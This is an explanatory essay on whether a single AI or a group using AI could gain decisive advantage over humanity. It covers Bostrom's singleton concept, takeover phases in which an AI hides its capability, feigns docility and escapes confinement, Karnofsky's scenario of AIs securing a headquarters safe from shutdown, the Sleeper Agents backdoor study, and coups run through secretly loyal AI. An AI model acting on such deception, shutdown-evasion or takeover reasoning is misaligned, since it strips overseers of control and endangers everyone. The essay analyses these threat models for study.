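# Could a single dominant agent override humanity's collective efforts?

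## What it means for one agent to outweigh everyone else

One danger that researchers associate with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that a single agent could become stronger than the rest of humanity combined and defeat any joint effort to stop it. The agent could be an AI system, many AI systems acting as one, or a state or small group of people that controls such systems. In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even against the world's combined forces.

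*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay that traces the history of the idea that one agent could outweigh everyone else, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first account of an "intelligence explosion", in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor until humans were far behind. Much of the later discussion uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University: "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage". Writers often conflate the two, which leads to errors in their arguments.

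### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be such an agency if independent space colonies were within reach.

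The definition doesn't specify who or what is in charge. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom counts even a shared moral code as a possible singleton. If the code required its followers to favour one another, and they could monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders would have reason to join, and the code might eventually govern all of world society without a ruler. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom sees a singleton as a way to solve arms races and other failures of coordination, but says that one could be good, bad or neutral. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several agents hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

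Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about the kind of machine that might end such a world. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports that some experts reserve the word for an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. This stronger definition assumes part of what is in dispute, namely that one mind could outdo everybody together, so Bostrom's is the better one to argue from.

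The other term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the same book. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes its definition in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*: an agent has this advantage when its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether a lead is sufficient depends on circumstances. According to the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be of little use for that purpose now. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An agent that could wreck civilisation but would perish in the counterattack does not have the advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage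 only if it undermined the ability of nuclear powers to threaten retaliation credibly.

An agent with the advantage would be able to form a singleton but could instead leave the world as it was. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, therefore separates the question of whether any project will gain the advantage from whether that project will use it to form a singleton. A singleton could also form without a dominant agent, for example if states frightened by a terrible war agreed to set one up.

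The early Cold War is the usual example of an unused advantage. For some years the United States alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers urged a preventive war. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes President Eisenhower's objection: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The episode shows a strong state declining to try for world domination, but it is doubtful that the attempt would have succeeded. One reader in the discussion under Grace's guide observed that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and he did not think that losing a few cities would have crippled it.

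*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) reports Bostrom's view that risk aversion and other factors that dissuade human organisations from seizing a chance at world domination would restrain an AI less. A government offered even odds of controlling the world or being ruined would probably refuse, but a machine that simply maximised its expected gains might accept.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes willingness in its definition, so an agent has the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own. This makes some sense, because a germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity might serve a terrorist group that had made its own members immune, whereas no democracy would use it. But combining ability and will obscures the possibility that an agent able to cause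 a catastrophe might be unwilling to do so. It therefore seems better to keep the two separate, as Bostrom does.

### Three comparisons of strength

The phrase "stronger than everyone else" is also ambiguous. It can mean stronger than any one rival, stronger than all rivals as they actually behave, or stronger than all of them perfectly united. Suppose one power holds 40 per cent of the world's strength and three others hold 20 per cent each. The leader is twice as strong as any rival but weaker than the three combined, so whether it prevails depends on what they do.

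| What the three smaller powers do | Strength on the leader's side | Strength against it |
|---|---|---|
| All three unite against the leader | 40 | 60 |
| Two resist, one stays out | 40 | 40 |
| One resists, two stay out | 40 | 20 |
| Two resist, one joins the leader | 60 | 40 |

While the leader's share is below 50 per cent, its three opponents can defeat it only if they all stay united, because it needs just one of them to form a majority. Once its share passes 50 per cent, it wins whatever they do.

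An agent can even be weaker than one of its rivals and still overcome them, given how they actually behave. Military coups work like this. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how small groups might use AI to seize power, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Those forces were strong enough to crush the plotters.

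Arguments that one agent could dominate differ in the opposition they consider. Showing that the United States could use AI to overpower China, or the reverse, would establish superiority over the strongest single rival, but extending that to the whole world would take further argument. Karnofsky's claim is about the combined forces of humanity, which are the hardest opponent to beat. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) also covers combined opposition, because it defines a decisive strategic advantage as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents, including uniting. Under Bostrom's looser wording, an agent that conquered a divided world would have achieved complete domination even if a united world could have stopped it.

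The percentages are a simplification because they treat power as one quantity that allies can add up. Nuclear weapons undermine that assumption, since a state with a fifth of the world's strength may still be able to inflict more damage than an attacker will accept. Political scientists have nonetheless learned a good deal from models built on little more than a distribution of resources. *Balance of Power and System Stability* describes a family of these models, by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose among others, in which a system without a central authority counts as stable when every state in it can guarantee its own continued existence. A weak state's guarantee depends on its partners actually coming to its aid.

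### Why the others may fail to unite

Sixty beats forty only if the sixty act, and groups often fail to act even in an interest that all their members share, which is known as the collective-action problem. One reason is free riding. Whoever resists the leader bears the burden while everyone benefits, so each party would like the others to go first. This temptation is fairly weak among three powers that are each indispensable, but much stronger among two hundred governments, most of which could barely affect the result. Mistrust can also prevent cooperation, even when nobody hopes to free ride. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, includes a range of cases in which both would rather pause together than race, yet each fears that the other will keep racing if it pauses. Groups may also wait too long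 to act. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain such power, those people will work to keep it, and it will be too late for restrictions. Waiting is easier because the danger is hard to measure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) remark that rivals cannot count AI as they can planes or missiles, and different governments are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

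### The steps to catastrophe

This kind of dominance ends in catastrophe only if an agent gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it, collective resistance fails, and the result is terrible and lasting.

An agent's chance of gaining such an advantage depends mainly on whether AI progress could speed up enough to put a leader far ahead. Whether the agent would use the advantage depends, according to Carlsmith, on how easy takeover would be. If an AI could take over the world very easily and by many different methods, it would have little reason to fear failure, and even a slight preference for being in control might be enough to motivate it. If takeover were difficult, a weak motive would not be enough, because the AI would have to weigh the chance of failing, any scruples it had about the means, and how well it could do by behaving itself.

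How much the failure of resistance adds to the chain depends on whether the agent could beat everyone united or only a divided world. In the first case it adds little, because the agent has more or less won once it decides to act. In the second, the agent also has to keep the world divided, and someone might bring the others together.

A singleton need not be bad, but if it is, the usual remedies are missing. Bostrom notes that when a single state ruins itself, competitors overtake it, neighbours may invade or intervene, some of its people leave, and better-run societies supply both technology and an example for reformers. None of this can help under a singleton, because there are no independent societies outside it. Surveillance and mind control might also stop challengers from arising within, in which case the singleton could last forever. "Lock-in" means that nobody else can any longer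 change one agent's rule or values.

All four things have to happen, so the route is no more probable than its least probable step. The steps are not independent, because a very large lead would make an agent more confident in acting, harder to resist and harder to remove afterwards. AI could also end badly without any single agent defeating anyone. Amadori and colleagues also describe paths on which people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them throughout the economy and government.

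### The candidates and the four positions

The dominant agent could be a single AI system, perhaps the first superintelligence. It could also be a large population of AI systems, whether copies of one model or products of several companies, that act together against human wishes. Such a population would need a common purpose. Grace points out that the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still not dominate anything, because different owners might be using them for different ends. Or the dominant agent could be a state or a small group of people, such as a company's leadership or a circle of officials, that commands AI systems powerful enough to make other people's consent unnecessary. In terms of international relations, Rendall and colleagues argue that a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy, with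 either the winning state at the top or, if the AI escaped control, the AI itself.

People hold four main positions on this question. The first is that AI systems with goals of their own could defeat humanity even if humanity united against them. The second is that AI will stay under control, but a few people or one state could use it to dominate everyone else. The third is that power will stay divided, because technology spreads and a small group that gets ahead will usually fall behind the larger world again. The fourth is that divided power is the greater danger, because rivals with no authority above them may race or fight their way into a disaster that a single decision-maker could have avoided.

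## The case that AI systems could defeat humanity combined

People who think AI systems could defeat a united humanity give two arguments. Bostrom, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that a single superintelligence could do it by being far cleverer than everyone else. Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could do it if there were a great many of them and they worked together.

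### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly larger set of mental faculties, which lets people pass on knowledge and build up technology over generations. A machine that exceeded humans by a much wider margin could accumulate knowledge and invent things far faster. Bostrom suggests comparing the gap between such a machine and humans to the gap between an average person and a beetle, and thinks it misleading to picture the machine as a scientific genius.

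Nick Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power, because we would learn little from an IQ score about what a superintelligent machine could do. In his terms, a system that does one of these tasks well enough has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | What it would allow an AI to do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
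| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
| Hacking | Seize computers, money, infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Create weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom sets a high bar for what counts as a superpower. An AI has the technology research superpower, for instance, only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, and the same goes for economic productivity and intelligence amplification. At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at a time. Since the definition already includes the comparison with all of humanity, Bostrom has to show that a real machine could meet it. He believes that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers. It wouldn't need them all at the start,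 because an AI that was good enough at AI research could give itself the other abilities, and one that was brilliant at strategy might get human programmers to improve it.

*Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of Grace's reading guide, includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis notes that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might therefore compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a person does to a mouse. In the discussion below the guide, Grace doubts that general intelligence explains human success. If people became powerful by storing and sharing knowledge, better ways of doing that may matter more than a cleverer individual mind. An AI might store and share knowledge better too, but this would be a different argument from Bostrom's.

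### From a lead to a singleton

A superintelligence could dominate only if it had no equals when it acted, so Bostrom has to explain how one project could get so far ahead. His explanation depends on a "crossover point", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world combined. Good's intelligence explosion would begin at that point.

Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model. Let *I* be the system's capability and *c* the constant effort that people put into improving it. Suppose also that improvement gets easier as capability rises, so that people working alone would double the system's capability every 18 months. Growth then follows the first equation before the system contributes anything, and the second once it adds its own ability to the human effort:

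d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

At the crossover point *I* equals *c*, so total effort has doubled. The next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At 18 months the formula gives infinity, which no physical machine could reach. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If each advance were harder to find than the last, growth would be slower and might not accelerate at all.

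A sharp acceleration at the end could turn a modest lead into a large one. Bostrom imagines a project that needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point and another three to reach strong superintelligence, with its nearest rival six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, and the rival doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15. That gives the leader three months to disable its competitors and make its position permanent. If both projects advanced at a steady pace, a six-month lead would matter much less.

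Bostrom adds that an AI could protect its lead better than a human organisation can. Firms and governments leak secrets because their members have interests of their own, and rivals can hire or bribe them. The parts of a single AI need not have separate interests, so it could avoid such leaks.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed, in the discussion under Grace's earlier guide, that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and with a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than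 to start stealing everyone else's. The argument that a single superintelligence could overpower humanity is therefore much weaker if governments see the change coming.

### How and why a superintelligence might take over

Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that can improve itself with their help. An intelligence explosion follows. In the third phase, the AI prepares in secret. It hides how capable it has become, pretends to be docile and, if its makers have isolated it, persuades them to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. It can then earn money, take control of laboratory equipment and hire people to do physical work. In the fourth phase, it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly, perhaps with a sudden strike by weapons it has already put in place.

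Bostrom borrows a scenario from Yudkowsky to show how an AI could get from software to physical power. The AI works out how to design proteins that assemble into tiny machines, orders the necessary DNA from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone to get the vials mixed. The first crude machines build better ones. Bostrom argues that a single pliable accomplice might be enough, although the scenario also assumes that the chemistry would work.

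An AI could act against humanity without hating anyone. According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged, are useful for a wide range of final goals. An AI that wanted more digits of pi would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to turn most of the planet into computing hardware.

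An AI with the chance to take over might not use it, as the Cold War example suggests. Bostrom gives several reasons besides risk aversion why a human organisation might hold back. People often follow moral rules or settle for a result that is good enough, whereas a machine might pursue its goal without limit. People also know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned, whereas a superintelligence might foresee the consequences more clearly. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 can then exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 can exclude the remaining 15. This gives everyone some reason not to start, but a single unified AI would have no such worry. Finally, conquest usually causes great loss of life and wealth, but it would cause much less if an agent could disarm every other country without hurting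 anybody.

Most of these are reasons why an AI *could* lack human restraint, but developers might succeed in giving a particular AI limited ambitions or firm scruples. The point about the cost of conquest applies equally to a government with the same technology.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares name no exact method

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is much more confident than Bostrom's. They mean the title literally, though a sympathetic reviewer explains in *Book Review* that the claim is about superintelligence built under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" to the claim that everyone dies.

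The condition about techniques matters because Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, and do not get the goals they train for. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would want strange things. Soares said in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

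The chapter on the conflict is titled "We'd Lose". In it, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how an AI confined to a computer could threaten anyone, and whether it would need a long time to develop decisive technology. Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* adds material on why trying to contain a superintelligence, or to keep up with one, would be risky. But they do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. The second part of the book tells a story of human extinction called "One Extinction Scenario".

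*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's one "easy call" is that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. How this would happen is a hard call. In the same way, a beginner who plays a leading chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, because he would have to be as good as the program to predict them. Bostrom similarly warns readers not to fix on the details of his scenarios, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human has thought of.

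This is a fair reply to someone who finds a flaw in one scenario and concludes that there is no danger, but it doesn't establish that the AI would win. The beginner can be confident of losing because chess programs have beaten people many times, both sides start with equal pieces, and skill decides the game. No superintelligence has a record against humanity, and it would start with fewer resources, since people own the factories, power stations and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that skill would matter nearly as much in the world as it does in chess to make the prediction an easy one.

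### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks Bostrom's argument will convince many readers, but in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he argues that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a human working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Such an AI would be dangerous because its owners could copy it.

The number of copies depends on how much computing power it takes to create the system and how much it takes to run it. Developers spend an enormous amount of computation on training a model, and far less on running it for an hour. Once training is over, the same computers are available to run copies. The calculation is:

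copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute one copy uses per second × seconds in a year)

In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training a model takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. By his comparisons, a workforce of several hundred million would be more than a thousand times the size of Google's staff, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the United States armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

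Karnofsky made this forecast in 2022 for a system that he supposed would arrive around 2036. He drew on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of human-level AI by comparison with biology, but he departed from her central estimates. He assumed a training run that used about ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036. Under one of her methods, there was only about a 30 per cent chance that this would be enough. He also assumed that running the system would take about a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Karnofsky says that her central assumptions would give even more copies. An AI that takes more computing power to train leaves its owner with more to run it on afterwards.

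The result is very sensitive to both inputs, as the figures below show. The last row is only an illustration and uses a training run closer in size to recent ones.

| Training compute (operations) | Use by one copy (operations per second) | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 30 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | about 160,000 |

A group of 160,000 is about the size of one large technology company's workforce. If human-level AI needed no more training than this estimate is based on, the first copies would be far fewer than humans, and the argument would depend almost entirely on how fast they could multiply. The calculation also assumes that the computers are still available after training. A developer that had rented them and spent its whole budget would need new money to run any copies, though a company that had just built a human-level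 AI would probably find investors.

Karnofsky expects the number of AI copies to grow quickly. The copies could work as scientists, software engineers and financial traders, and their owners could spend the earnings on more hardware. The copies could also look for ways to run more of themselves on existing hardware. He thinks this could lead to billions of AIs and a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He admits the speed is hard to estimate. Hundreds of millions of new workers would need somebody to organise them, and a new medicine still has to go through trials before anyone can sell it, so the first year's earnings might be smaller than one would expect from so many workers.

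### A base safe from shutdown

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for the AIs. He considers how the AIs might get what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without interference.

The AIs might recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment after a takeover. These allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only ordinary human property. The AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's computers to appear to work for the company while working for themselves. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they might simply defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

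From this base, the AIs could earn more money, develop weapons and build robots with hidden controls. Outsiders might notice something was wrong but hesitate to attack, just as they do with many small countries that could do serious damage in return. They might also disagree about how dangerous the AIs at the base were. When those AIs went on the offensive, AIs working elsewhere could join them. People could shut down any system they saw doing this, but they would lose the use of their own servers and robots when they most needed them.

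Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily help. Karnofsky, using an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares a world with plenty of computing hardware and few AIs using it to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto rented or hacked machines with little competition for them.

Karnofsky also doubts that warning signs would save humanity. He compares the AIs to a population on the verge of revolution, whose members avoid hopeless isolated attacks but rise up together very quickly once they see a chance to succeed. He expects scattered incidents in which AI systems steal, lie or break into computers, but not a general decision to stop using AI. However, people who realised that AI systems were attacking them would also have a powerful reason to unite quickly. Their success would depend largely on whether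 they still controlled enough weapons and infrastructure by then.

### What each argument assumes

The argument from a single superintelligence has four main premises:

1. Developers can build an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and persuasion.
2. Progress near the end is so fast, or so well hidden, that this AI has no equal when it acts.
3. The AI has goals that conflict with human survival or freedom, and is willing to act on them.
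4. Superior thinking is enough to gain superior physical power before anyone can stop it.

Karnofsky's argument can do without the first two, but it needs others:

1. Developers can build an AI that does roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer.
2. Running it is so much cheaper than training it that huge numbers of copies are possible, or a smaller number can multiply quickly.
3. The copies can turn their work into money, hardware and weapons, and find somewhere safe from shutdown.
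4. They want to overthrow humanity, and AI systems across the world coordinate with one another to do it.

Karnofsky assumes the last of these. His premise begins "For some weird reason, humans consistently design AI systems" that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. His only comment on how the systems would cooperate is a footnote saying that there seem to be many options, such as sending each other emails. This approach is reasonable for showing what AI systems could do, and Karnofsky thinks that ability alone should worry people before they have settled any question of motive. But he relies on the same assumption when he answers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep each other in check. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans. That is true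 only if all the AIs are on the same side, and they would not be if copies worked faithfully for different owners.

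## The case that a few people or one state could dominate with AI

If every copy of an AI worked faithfully for its owner, the copies would have no common cause against humanity, but some owners would command far more copies than others. The second position assumes that developers succeed in making AI obedient, and holds that obedient AI could let a president, a general or the head of an AI company dominate everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats human takeover as a separate challenge from misaligned AI. Solving misalignment would not remove the risk of human takeover, and might even increase it, since an AI that ignores orders would be of little use to a would-be dictator.

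### The check that human cooperation provides

In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but gives his own view, points out that rulers have needed soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run the state, and people willing to pay taxes. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who observed that only opinion supports political leaders. Ball worries that autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, AI could replace most of the officials, and the output of data centres could replace the taxes on human work. Such a government would no longer need to bargain with its population, and elections might continue even though voters had lost real power over the state.

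The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 shows how people can check a seizure of power by refusing orders. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded overwhelming force, but the coup collapsed within three days. Officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, whereas machines built to obey the chain of command would have attacked.

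People's refusal to follow orders is an unreliable protection, because many armies have fired on crowds when told to. The possibility of refusal still restrains rulers, who can't be sure beforehand what their troops will do. Automation would weaken that restraint well before it replaced every soldier. A ruler who needed 100 technicians instead of 100,000 soldiers could choose them for loyalty and pay them very well, rather than worry about the mood of a whole army. AI would probably replace officials sooner than soldiers, since it can do paperwork from a data centre but needs robots or drones to patrol a street. People would also have to build and repair those machines until other machines could do it.

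Ball's argument assumes that AI systems will obey whoever is in charge. Developers could instead build systems that refuse unlawful orders, and automation might then even strengthen the check. The risk therefore depends largely on whose orders the systems follow and who can change that.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI is more capable than people in every area, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

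The first is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. A head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that answer to him. This could begin without a plot, because governments would have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money and keeping soldiers out of danger, and commanders normally want forces that follow orders. It becomes dangerous when so much of the state is automated that the remaining people could not stop an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the instruction. They also want governments to divide control over military AI among several officials.

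Such rules would be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two people may each claim to be the lawful president. An AI that refused orders whenever the law was unclear would be of limited use in a war, but an AI that decided which claimant was lawful would be choosing the government. Dividing control avoids some of this difficulty because it leaves the decision to several people.

The second route is a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to an AI system's training, most obviously a senior figure at the company that makes it, secretly makes it loyal to himself. The system behaves properly during testing, the armed forces adopt it, and it later turns on the government. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to do more and more of the work of building new AI, so a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and the plotter would not have to tamper with each one.

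Some evidence suggests that ordinary training would not remove such a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had planted a simple trigger themselves. It would be much harder to build an AI that could recognise the right moment for a coup and hide its purpose from determined investigators until then.

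To guard against hidden loyalties, Davidson and colleagues propose outside audits of AI systems and of how developers make them, and security strict enough to prevent anyone from altering a system unobserved. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control all the armed forces. The suppliers would have to be truly independent, because two companies that used the same AI to write their code might share that AI's flaws.

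The third route is exclusive access, in which a few people in a company or government keep the strongest AI for themselves. This would give them the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers, weapons designers and persuaders. They could use it to win contracts, discredit opponents and gain influence over officials long before they did anything that looked like a coup. Keeping this secret is difficult today because an AI company needs many engineers, any of whom might reveal it, but far fewer people would have to know if AI did the engineering.

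Davidson and colleagues propose increasing official oversight of the leading projects and sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties, so that those who are supposed to supervise the powerful have AI of similar quality. On a larger scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and between countries.

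Sharing a system more widely adds risk, because every additional user might misuse it or let someone steal it. Ball accepts this. He does not think power is well balanced in a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people, and he prefers checks among several strong parties to the most radical decentralisation. He compares these checks to a solar system, in which bodies of very different sizes hold one another in orbit.

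All these safeguards need people to apply them in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological change happening while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that AI could speed up research tenfold without speeding up human thought, and that many institutions also run on rigid schedules. A court that takes a year to decide who commands an automated army may rule long after the matter is settled.

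A commenter in the discussion of Forethought's study argues that anyone who attempts a coup through AI has to trust the AI with the power to carry it out, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI has goals of its own, it may keep the power it seizes. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand the power back, this would be a sign that developers had succeeded in aligning it. A cautious plotter would have reason to wait for better evidence of the AI's loyalty, but a reckless one, or one who expected a rival to move first, might not wait. A human coup could therefore lead to the AI takeover described by Bostrom and Karnofsky.

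### From one country to the world

A successful coup delivers one country. To dominate the rest of humanity, the new ruler would still have to:

1. hold the country without ruining the economy and the AI industry that made it worth seizing;
2. keep ahead of foreign competitors in AI, or grow so much faster that their combined resources no longer mattered;
3. turn that lead into power over states that have armies, and in several cases nuclear weapons, of their own;
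4. do all this before those states combined against him.

The third step looks weakest. A coup works by taking over existing institutions. The plotter doesn't have to defeat the national army if it accepts his orders, or if his machines have replaced it. But foreign armies aren't under his command, and automating his own doesn't weaken their will to resist. Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky when opponents have significant powers. He also thinks an agency with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up, particularly in the technologies its security depended on, but that assumes the lead is already decisive.

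AI systems with hidden loyalties might let someone take over other countries without defeating their armies. If many governments ran their forces and ministries on AI systems from one country, whoever had corrupted those systems could carry out several coups at once. That person might also help friendly factions seize power abroad, which would take fewer resources than conquest. But this works best against allies, because they buy the leading country's technology. Rival powers have the strongest reason to build their own AI, and allies would have the same reason if the leading country openly became a dictatorship. A dictator would also depend on other countries for hardware, since factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands.

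A state could try to dominate the world without a coup at home. An elected government might use its lead in AI to disarm its rivals, perhaps sincerely believing that they would otherwise do the same to it. The ordinary checks on its power would still operate, so voters, officials or soldiers might object, as Eisenhower did to a preventive war. A coup in the leading country would not by itself give the new ruler control of the rest of the world, but it would make an attempt easier by removing some of the people who might have objected.

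### What AI company leaders said in 2026

People building the most advanced AI systems have described this danger in public. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says he prefers a future in which people share power widely to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and says that AI companies should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, a summary of his speech at the India AI Impact Summit, he warned that centralising power risked ruin. He also said that most of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres by the end of 2028, though he was unsure of the date. In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan for the company. ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman’s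 current plans for ‘phase 3’ of OpenAI?* (2026) reports that they did not want power concentrated in the hands of developers.

Altman returned to the subject in September, in posts quoted by The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. He named "too much concentration of power" and loss of control to AI as the two main dangers, and said the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for slower progress so that work on reducing the risks could keep up. Amodei had written about the seizure of power in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which discussed autocratic governments at length but also named AI companies, including by implication his own, among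 those who might abuse the technology.

Amodei has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *All Watched Over* (2026) asks who would rule this country, the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. The essay also says concentration might be the "default path", because better AI has so far required more computing power, data and electricity, so the strongest systems are moving into larger data centres that few organisations can afford.

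*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, developers slow down and bring their systems under control, but a small committee of company executives and government officials then controls the superintelligence and, through it, humanity's future.

These statements show that the worry is common among people who know the technology well, but they are weak evidence about how likely such domination is. Company leaders may gain from describing their products as world-changing. Altman's main remedy, putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, also suits OpenAI. A customer who uses a model over the internet does not control it, because the company can still withdraw the service, change the model's behaviour or keep a stronger version for itself. Altman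 himself can imagine periods when OpenAI would give users less power for the sake of greater safety. That may be the right decision, but OpenAI would make it, not its users.

### Whether such a regime could be permanent

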